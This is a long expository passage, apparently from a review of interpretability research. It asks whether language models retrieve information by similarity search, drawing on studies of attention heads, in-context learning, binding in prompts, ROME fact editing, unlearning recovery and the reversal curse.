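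The same tendency appears in multiple-choice questions. When the model is asked when the Second World War ended, features for a correct answer are active on the option "1945". The heads that carry the option's letter to the end of the prompt always attend to these features, because of the constant, and attend more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The attention score therefore increases for a pair of features that are related but not similar, one for being about to answer and one for a correct answer.

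Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores rather than attention weights, and that finding the important competing tokens still takes manual inspection.

### Heads that respond to a clash

Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, two sets of attention heads connect the colour word directly to "banana". Concordance heads have higher attention scores when the colour fits the fruit, as with "yellow" and "banana", and discordance heads have higher scores when it doesn't, as with "red" and "banana". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

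The researchers then suppressed a feature for yellow and added one for red in the queries of these heads, leaving the prompt unchanged. The concordance heads' attention to "banana" fell, the discordance heads' attention rose, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of even one such head could change the answer. Changing a no to a yes through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing a yes to a no through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that an answer has to pass several checks to be accepted as right, but can be rejected for one clear mismatch.

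The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" that represents numbers five apart interacts with the feature for "5", and the concordance heads attend. If the 5 is replaced with a 6, the discordance heads attend instead. The model seems to check a property of the sum without first computing the answer.

These roles also show in the weights. The eigenvalues of M tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. A discordance head still computes a dot product and attends most to the key with the highest score, but a high score indicates a mismatch.

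In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for examining attention heads across many texts, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this reversal in another head of the same model. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their average cosine similarity is 0.17 before the matrices act, but −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys, with the averages over countries and cities subtracted. Between the country's query and the keys of foreign cities, it is 0.01.

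The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. But many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does.

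### Likeness within a small subspace

An attention head can make matching tokens alike in the few dimensions it uses, even if they are unlike overall. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, show how to find those dimensions. For each query, they take two keys that differ in only one property, where the first key has the same value as the query and the second doesn't. They average the outer products of queries and keys over many matching pairs, then subtract the same average for mismatched pairs. This cancels everything unrelated to the property and leaves the query and key directions that represent it.

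The first test of the method used a single attention head trained to find one of 16 items. Each item had two hidden properties, and a selector vector had the same properties as the item the head should find. Different random matrices encoded the properties in the selector and in the items, so a selector didn't initially resemble its item. The trained head mapped each selector close to its item. In one case, a property consisted of three yes-or-no values, and queries and keys with the same values landed on the same corner of a cube within the three dimensions that the method picked out.

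Lee and colleagues then swapped two items' coordinates in the dimensions for both properties, leaving the rest of their keys unchanged. All the attention moved from the original item to the other, whereas swapping the same number of random dimensions moved much less. The method finds only properties that a researcher thinks to test, and it miscounted the dimensions when the head had too few to keep the two properties apart. Lee and colleagues have also used it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where it isolates small subspaces for categories of words and for links between items mentioned together.

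Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for such directions without choosing a property first. They break M into pairs of directions, one read from the current token and one from the earlier token, and find which pairs a head needs to attend where it does. Their main test used sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Most signals that drove attention ran along a single pair of directions. Removing some of them often affected the model's performance on the task, although the altered representations kept a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the originals. Short descriptions fitted the signals better than chance in 63% of cases in GPT-2, 50% in a small Pythia model and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, so much of what makes heads attend still has no simple description.

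HeadVis describes a head that finds the answer in multiple-choice questions and also serves other tasks that require the model to pick out relevant content, such as labelling the sentiment of a text. The features that mark relevant content in these tasks are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, so a search over whole representations would treat them as unrelated. The head's key matrix maps them close together, which makes them similar for this head. By contrast, an earlier head has at least three unrelated behaviours, and no single notion of similarity covers them all. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split 1776 in two. The last behaviour is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986, and the feature pairs did not reveal that limit.

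A head's attention score is by definition a dot product in the head's own space, so any head can be said to measure similarity there, including the head for the foreign city. But calling the score "similarity" helps predict what a head will attend to only if we also know how the head maps tokens into that space.

### Attention to position and to the first token

Some attention depends on a token's position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, so the first layer's scores contain a term comparing content with content, a term comparing position with position, and two mixed terms. The BLOOM models subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each token of distance. At a penalty of 0.1 per token, the score of a token 100 places back drops by 10, which divides its weight by about 22,000 regardless of its content.

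Most recent models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the same query and key get different scores at different distances. The rotation also interferes with search. Mazaré and colleagues built one index from rotated keys and another from the same keys before rotation, and used each to find a sentence hidden in prompts of 128,000 to 500,000 tokens. Accuracy was 69% with the rotated keys and 99% with the unrotated ones.

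The most extreme case is the first token of a prompt, called an attention sink. Its key is an outlier that has a large dot product with the queries regardless of the rest of the text. In Llama models this token is usually just a marker for the start of the text, so it contains nothing to retrieve. It may get this weight partly because a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. The most recent tokens also get higher scores than the rest, and systems that approximate attention by search usually keep the first and most recent tokens without searching for them.

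Keeping only those tokens is sometimes enough. Mazaré and colleagues limited Llama 3.1 8B to the first token and the latest 2,047 in prompts of 100,000 tokens or more. Its score stayed at 32% on a code-debugging task and fell only from 48% to 47% on multiple-choice questions about long texts. On those tasks the model either didn't need the distant tokens or couldn't use them. But when it had to find a sentence hidden in up to 128,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 100% to 9%.

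## Do models treat examples and facts in the prompt as neighbours to be matched?

A user who wants a model to sort messages into complaints and praise can put a few labelled messages in the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one. The model usually picks up the task without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers disagree about what it does with the examples.

A nearest-neighbour learner copies the labels of the examples most like the new message. A gradient-descent learner treats the prompt as a small training set, fits one rule to all the examples and applies it to the new message. A model that recognises the task already learned to separate complaints from praise in training, and uses the examples only as a cue to do so.

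These accounts predict different mistakes. If the user swaps all the labels, so that complaints are labelled "praise", the nearest-neighbour and gradient-descent learners will swap their answers too, while a model that only recognises the task will answer as before. If the user changes the label of one example that is very unlike the new message, the change won't affect the nearest-neighbour learner's answer, but it may shift the gradient-descent learner's rule, which is fitted to all the examples.

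Li and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can learn the nearest-neighbour rule. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier match. Neither finding establishes what large models do with ordinary labelled text.

### The same examples given to simpler classifiers

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same labelled examples and compared their answers on six text-classification datasets. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), took a majority vote among the examples. The other, logistic regression, found the word weights that best fit all the labels, which is the kind of solution gradient descent produces. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, and how closely GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed with each classifier's on 50 test texts per dataset. An agreement of 1 means identical answers, and 0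 means no more agreement than chance.

| Dataset | kNN | Logistic regression | Three language models | Agreement with kNN | Agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category (news topics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50–0.78 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
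| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment of tweets) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to kNN than to logistic regression, but the margin is small. Averaged over the six datasets, GPT-4o-mini's agreement is 0.49 with kNN and 0.48 with logistic regression, and on two datasets the model agrees more with logistic regression.

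Agreement with kNN was higher on datasets where a human judge found more of the examples relevant to the test text. With ten examples the correlation was 0.73, though it rests on only six datasets. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models rely on the examples when these are relevant and otherwise on what they learned in training. The SST-2 results fit this suggestion, because GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 with either one example or thirty. The examples hardly mattered there, as one would expect if the model recognised the task. They did help on SemEval-2019, where GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.58 with one example to 0.74 with thirty. Logistic regression rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on the same dataset, while kNN reached only 0.47.

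The design limits what the study can show about retrieval inside a model. A separate program searched the training data and picked the ten examples with the highest cosine similarity to each test text, so the search for neighbours was over before any language model read the prompt. The kNN classifier gave all ten examples an equal vote. Logistic regression worked from word counts, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

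Two classifiers can give similar answers without using a similar mechanism. On AG News, any two classifiers that are each right 88% of the time must agree on at least 76% of the texts, however they work. Classifiers with similar accuracy can also give quite different answers. On AuTexTification, kNN and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 and 0.58 but agreed barely more often than chance.

### Attention weights as votes

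Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked inside a model for evidence that it predicts by averaging the labels of similar examples. They first proved that, under certain conditions, the ideal prediction from a prompt approaches a Nadaraya–Watson average as the number of examples grows. This is an average of the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the new text. The proof assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unobserved state. It also leaves an error that grows as the task differs more from the training text.

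They then had GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, classify SST-2 reviews. For each attention head, they took a vote among the examples' labels, weighting each label by the last token's attention to that example. The votes of the best of the model's 448 heads matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. Most heads that did well were in a few adjacent middle layers.

When Han and colleagues weighted the votes with two standard sentence encoders instead, accuracy was 50% and 52%, about what guessing between two labels would give, so general similarity of meaning could not have produced this result. The successful heads tended to attend to examples that led the model to predict similar next words to the new review when it was given each text alone. The correlation was modest, but it suggests that two reviews count as neighbours here when the model would continue them in the same way, even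 if they are about different films.

With similarity of this kind, it is hard to tell whether the model classifies a new review by matching it to examples or has already classified it. If earlier layers already encode the review as negative, a later head may attend to negative examples for that reason. The labels of those examples would then agree with the model's answer without having produced it. Changing the attention weights and checking the effect on the answer could rule this out, but only recording the weights can't.

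Han and colleagues also name two findings that their account doesn't explain. The order of the examples affects a model's answers, although a weighted average is the same in any order. And models are robust to random labels in the prompt, as Min and colleagues found in 2022, although an average of random labels should be useless. Task recognition does predict this robustness.

### One step of gradient descent

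Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, made the best-known case for the gradient-descent account. On this view, a transformer's attention layers in effect train a small model on the examples in the prompt while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. The basic construction uses attention without the softmax. Suppose the small model predicts a number y as w·x, starts with w at zero and takes one step to reduce its squared error, with learning rate η. Its weights and its prediction for a new input x are then

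w = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

w·x = η[(x₁·x)y₁ + … + (xₙ·x)yₙ]

An attention head without softmax computes the second line if its keys are the examples' inputs, its values are their labels and its query is the new input. This is again the dual form of a linear layer, with examples from the prompt in place of training examples. The sum is both a step of gradient descent and a vote weighted by similarity, so the two accounts don't conflict at this level.

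Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the result to softmax attention and to classification. They showed that, for input vectors of length one, a softmax head can perform one step of gradient descent with a Gaussian kernel. The step gets smaller when many examples lie close to the new input. They also trained one-layer transformers on an artificial task in which each point on a sphere belongs to the class of the nearest hidden reference vector. The trained networks behaved much like this construction.

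Gradient descent and neighbour matching can differ when gradient descent takes more than one step. Suppose an example with label +1 appears three times in the prompt and has a similarity of 0.5 to the new input, while an example with label −1 appears once and has a similarity of 0.9. One step of gradient descent from zero gives a score proportional to 3 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so the answer is +1. If training continues until the model fits the examples perfectly, the answer becomes −1, because the extra copies add nothing once the model predicts their label correctly. Copying the label of the single nearest example also gives −1, so the two accounts can still reach the same answer for different reasons.

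Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method, makes the same correction for examples that resemble one another. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters against this method. The models saw up to 49 input-output pairs from a random function and predicted the output for a new input. Their errors were well below those of a rule that copies the output of the closest input, and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of pairs grew.

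This is evidence against copying one neighbour, but not against averaging several. The researchers gave the noise in each output the same variance as the function itself, so copying one output copies all its noise, while averaging a few nearby outputs cancels some of it.

The evidence that large language models carry out gradient descent on natural text is weaker than the mathematics. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined studies that had measured how closely in-context learning resembles gradient descent in realistic models. Untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained models. The paper also points out that in ordinary gradient descent, the change to an early layer depends on an error signal from later layers, whereas an early layer in a transformer reading a prompt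 can use only what the layers below it have produced. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit matched the models significantly better.

The label "gradient descent" can also be true by construction. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that removing the prompt and slightly changing a transformer block's MLP weights can give exactly the same output as keeping the prompt. Each further token changes the equivalent weights a little more, and this sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. The identity holds even for untrained weights. The researchers regard the size and direction of each change as the informative part, since these measure how much a token altered the attention output.

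### General rules and memorised tasks

A model can also search for tasks it saw in training, rather than for examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers trained on three families of artificial tasks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the tasks in the training data, and weights each task by how well it fits the prompt. The generalising predictor allows for any task of the same family.

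In one family, the model is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the prompt shows six red balls and four blue ones. This draw is 81 times more likely from the first urn than from the second, so the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on the first and predicts red with a probability of 89%. The generalising predictor, which starts by treating every mixture as equally likely, just counts the balls in the prompt and gives red a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%. The memorising predictor resembles a soft nearest-neighbour search, but its neighbours are the urns from training, not the balls in the prompt.

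The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when training included few tasks and like the generalising one when it included many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalised, then moved towards memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy on the training data, which favours memorising, and simplicity, which favours the general rule. A weighted average of the two predictors, with three adjustable parameters and no access to the transformers' weights, matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training.

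A plain kernel method shows the same progression. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies kernel regression on prompts that each contain a few examples of a linear relationship. The method compares the whole prompt with every training prompt, using a fixed measure of similarity. It has no attention and learns no features. Given enough training prompts, it handles linear relationships that it never saw in training. With still more training prompts, it gets worse at unseen relationships because its answers move towards the nearest relationship from training.

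In this setting, the general rule is approximately a simplified version of the memorised solution. The method learns simple expressions in the prompt's numbers before complicated ones, and the general rule needs only products of three numbers, as in the one-step formula above, where each term multiplies a label, a part of an example's input and a part of the new input.

Learning a new task from a prompt therefore does not prove that a model uses more than similarity. Turnbull and Simon's method predicts from similarity to training prompts by design, and it still learns new relationships. However, their main example is tiny, with inputs of five numbers and seven examples per prompt, and they note that learning features makes in-context learning more efficient. They also found a related effect in transformers, where removing the finer statistical irregularities from the set of training tasks,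 without changing the number of tasks, substantially delayed memorisation.

### Facts found by position, name or pointer

A model must also track which facts in a prompt go with which person or thing. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and a question about what Ann loves, it has to connect Ann with pie rather than jam, a task known as binding. General similarity between words doesn't help, because "Ann" is no closer in meaning to "pie" than to "jam".

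*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could find the answer. It could store the fact that Ann was in the second clause and return the food from that clause (a positional mechanism). It could look up the food stored with the name "Ann" (a lexical mechanism). Or it could use a direct pointer to the token "pie" that an earlier step set up (a reflexive mechanism).

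They tell these apart by running a model on two prompts and copying the vector at the final token, in the layer just before the model fetches the answer, from one run into the other. The run that receives the vector has this prompt:

*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?*

The vector comes from a run with this one:

*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

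Each mechanism predicts a different answer in the receiving run, and none of them is "tea", the answer it would give without the intervention.

| What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| "the second clause" | jam |
| "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |

Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, had favoured the positional mechanism, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 clauses. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The positional signal was blurred there, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the indicated one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had much sharper signals, which compensated for the blurring.

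Which of the two took over depended on word order. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the representation at "tea" can include "Tim", but not the reverse. A question about what Tim loves can therefore match the name stored at "tea". A question about who loves tea would need to match "tea" stored at "Tim", which isn't there, so the models used the pointer instead.

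A pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie". To tell them apart, the researchers copied the vector from a prompt in which Ann loves cod into one that doesn't mention cod. The model didn't answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer whose target was missing from the new prompt. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, the model did answer "cod".

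The researchers found this mixture in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, they also built a formula that adds a bell curve around the indicated position to a spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 when compared with the model's answers after interventions. A version using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly over the list. When the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, which may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long prompts.

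### References that tokens match on later

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced such a search through the layers of Llama 3 70B. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Each story is followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

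The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second drink". It copies the labels of the character and the container to the token for the drink, where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same labels to the final token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and the two have a high dot product. The head retrieves only the label "second drink". A later step uses that label in the same way to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback. Unlike an induction head, a lookback needs a copy of the same reference in both the address and the pointer.

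To test this, they ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and her cup holds tea, and copied the vector at the final token into the run on the first story. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector had carried the label "first drink", and in the first story that is beer. Copying it after layer 56 gave "tea", because by then the model had replaced the label with the word itself. A lookup that went straight from "Carla" to her drink would not produce "beer". The result held across the 80 pairs of stories they tested, though all the stories follow the same simple template.

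### Similarity search or exact lookup

All these mechanisms find their targets by comparing queries with keys, so in form they are all similarity searches. They differ in whether they also support close but inexact matches. The positional mechanism in long lists behaves most like nearest-neighbour search, because its errors fall on neighbouring clauses, though these are close in position and need not be alike in content. Matching on a name is closer to an exact lookup, since clauses with other names get almost no support. The reflexive pointer is closer still, because it identifies one token after an earlier step has searched for the right fact.

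An architecture that allows only exact matches helps show how much of this work needs similarity. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) built transformers whose queries and keys are strings of 64 binary digits. Each head returns the value of the most recent key identical to its query, or zero if there is none. Ordinary attention would also give weight to near matches, which these heads ignore. If each digit is 1 or −1, a key identical to the query scores 8 and a key that differs in one digit scores 7.75, so ordinary attention would give them weights of 56% and 44% if these are the only two keys.

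On a test of recalling arbitrary pairs of tokens, small exact-match models could store and retrieve many pairs, as ordinary transformers can, so this simplest kind of binding does not require similarity. On ordinary text, Brösamle's larger exact-match models, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted only about as well as ordinary transformers with slightly more than half as many parameters. They were also clearly worse at recalling rare phrases and at finding a hidden item in a long prompt. Part of the gap may come from training, since exact matching gives gradient descent no signal that a near miss is close, and Brösamle calls the workaround for this a first attempt.

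## Are learned facts stored as separate records?

Unlike the KV cache, the weights have no visible entries. People who call them a database usually assume that each learned fact still has its own record, such as one that links the Space Needle to Seattle. If they are right, each record should be in a particular place, and an engineer should be able to change it without affecting others. Any cue that identifies the record should also retrieve it, as a library catalogue finds a book by author or title. Experiments only partly support these predictions.

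### Tracing a fact to a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. The researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the model unchanged and save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector must carry information the answer depends on.

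Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact.

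### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Meng and colleagues tested this account by trying to overwrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as an outer-product memory. The key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, and the value is the layer's output.

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activity at the last token, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

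new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The term in brackets is the required correction to the layer's output. The dot product of u with k\* is 1, so the new key receives the whole correction. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the layer's keys overlap. Its inverse turns u away from other common keys so that they receive as little of the correction as possible.

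The earlier two-capital memory shows the effect. Its keys are (1, 0) for "France" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Italy", its values are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and its matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The formula for making Rome the capital of France gives u = (1, −0.75) and a correction of (−1, 1). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0.5). "France" now returns "Rome", and "Italy" still does, because its dot product with u is zero. The edit changed only one of the two facts but all four numbers in the matrix, so a fact can be edited separately even when it isn't stored in a separate part of the matrix.

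After editing facts in real models, Meng and colleagues counted how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, and how often similar subjects kept their true answers. A rival method edits a few "knowledge neurons", chosen for their influence on the model's answer about a fact.

| Model and method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
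| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16% | 19% | 83% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 97% | 10% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Curie as a physician in several wordings, but its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field didn't change. This is the best evidence for separate records in this line of work. It shows that one can write a new association into a trained layer with little effect on related facts. But the editing formula doesn't need an old record to replace, since it would make a matrix of random numbers return v\* for k\* just as well. The fact-storing MLPs that Garcia and colleagues built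 without training likewise show that a network can hold facts in this form, but not that trained networks do.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that holds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact separately and tried to overwrite it at nine layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually operate, yet ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tried except the last.

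The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening facts. It helped most when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the tracing, where it explained about 3% more of the variation.

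Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A change in one layer can override what the others add to the residual stream, so a successful edit may leave the old fact where it was and add a stronger one elsewhere. The result undermines the use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored, but it doesn't refute tracing, which shows where a model's representations carry information during a run.

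Where facts are stored may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention.

### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported that they had traced individual facts to between two and five MLP neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to a rule of grammar, the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural in every pair containing "these" or "those", and another for the singular in 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that". By their measures, grammar was about as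 localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, but also "scattered", a word that often precedes plurals without requiring them. The neuron seems to track which words often occur together. Editing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which editing facts this way produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases. They call the knowledge-neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and propose that MLP layers store patterns of word use.

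The comparison with grammar doesn't rule out separate records, because a model could store rules and facts in the same way. The weak effect of the edits is stronger evidence against separate records. If two to five neurons held the whole fact, switching them off should usually remove the answer.

### What changes when one fact changes

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME more strictly, by checking whether its edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed the original sentence as intended, but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. They then edited it to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Across larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME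 succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edited prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

Edits also often fail to carry over to facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit changes a model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, its answer about the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues report an earlier finding that edits carried over to about 90% of rephrased prompts but only about 50% of questions about such consequences.

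Missed consequences are what we would expect from separate records. In an ordinary database, changing the university in one field leaves a separate field for the city unchanged until someone updates it. The toothache case is harder to reconcile with a record about a thing in the world, because the edit was attached to a wording. ROME computes its key from the neurons' activity on the subject's last token, so a different word for the same complaint gives a different key.

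Another worry is that tests check whether an edited model gives the new answer, but not whether it withholds that answer when it should. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds such checks, including negated statements and requests to judge whether a claim is true. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris shouldn't complete "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris". The paper reports that even the best current methods often rely on shortcuts, and it compares the prevailing approach to an adversarial attack, in which someone finds an input or a change that forces a chosen output. ROME's search for v\* fits that description fairly well, because it accepts any vector that makes the target word likely.

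A test of neighbouring subjects can also miss side effects elsewhere. An edit that stops a model from reciting a passage might suppress the passage's words in other contexts too. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore checks other contexts that call for the same words, as well as random text and general benchmarks. It repeats the general checks as 100 edits accumulate in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, because damage too small to notice after one edit may add up.

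### Removed facts that come back

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model completely, such as private data or dangerous technical information. Methods for doing this are called unlearning. If each fact were stored as a separate record, removing a fact would mean deleting its record, and the fact should return only if the model were taught it again.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a widely used method that trains a model to give near-random outputs on a restricted subject. The researchers ran the original model up to a chosen layer, then passed its representations to the RMU-trained model, which ran the remaining layers. When they switched models at layer 6, accuracy on the restricted subject jumped back to its original level, even though the representations still passed through layers 7 and 8, which RMU had edited.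 With another method, ELM, accuracy recovered gradually, and full recovery required replacing the output of almost all the edited layers.

The original model may have supplied the missing knowledge in this test, since its early layers had already processed the question. To check this, the researchers calculated a correction from the unlearned model alone. The correction recovered part of the lost accuracy, so at least some of the knowledge had survived.

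Other studies restore facts without borrowing another model's representations. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that paraphrased or adversarial questions can recover them, because fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves knowledge without eliminating it. The problem is worse when the target is a whole person or thing, whose facts are tied to many others. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words of a question, and presents prompts designed to emphasise those words again. Further training, even on text that looks harmless, can also undo the removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause.

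These results are consistent with both records and distributed storage. If each fact had its own record, training could block the usual route to the record but leave it intact, so the fact could still be retrieved another way. Facts spread over many weights would also come back if training weakened some of their traces and missed others. The experiments show that current methods often block access to knowledge instead of deleting it. A method that reliably deleted single facts would be much better evidence for records.

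### Facts that work in one direction

In a catalogue with complete records, it would be as easy to find "Tom Cruise" from his mother's name, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", as the reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often recall such a link in only one direction. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name came first in every paraphrase of some facts, and the description came first in every paraphrase of others.

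| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

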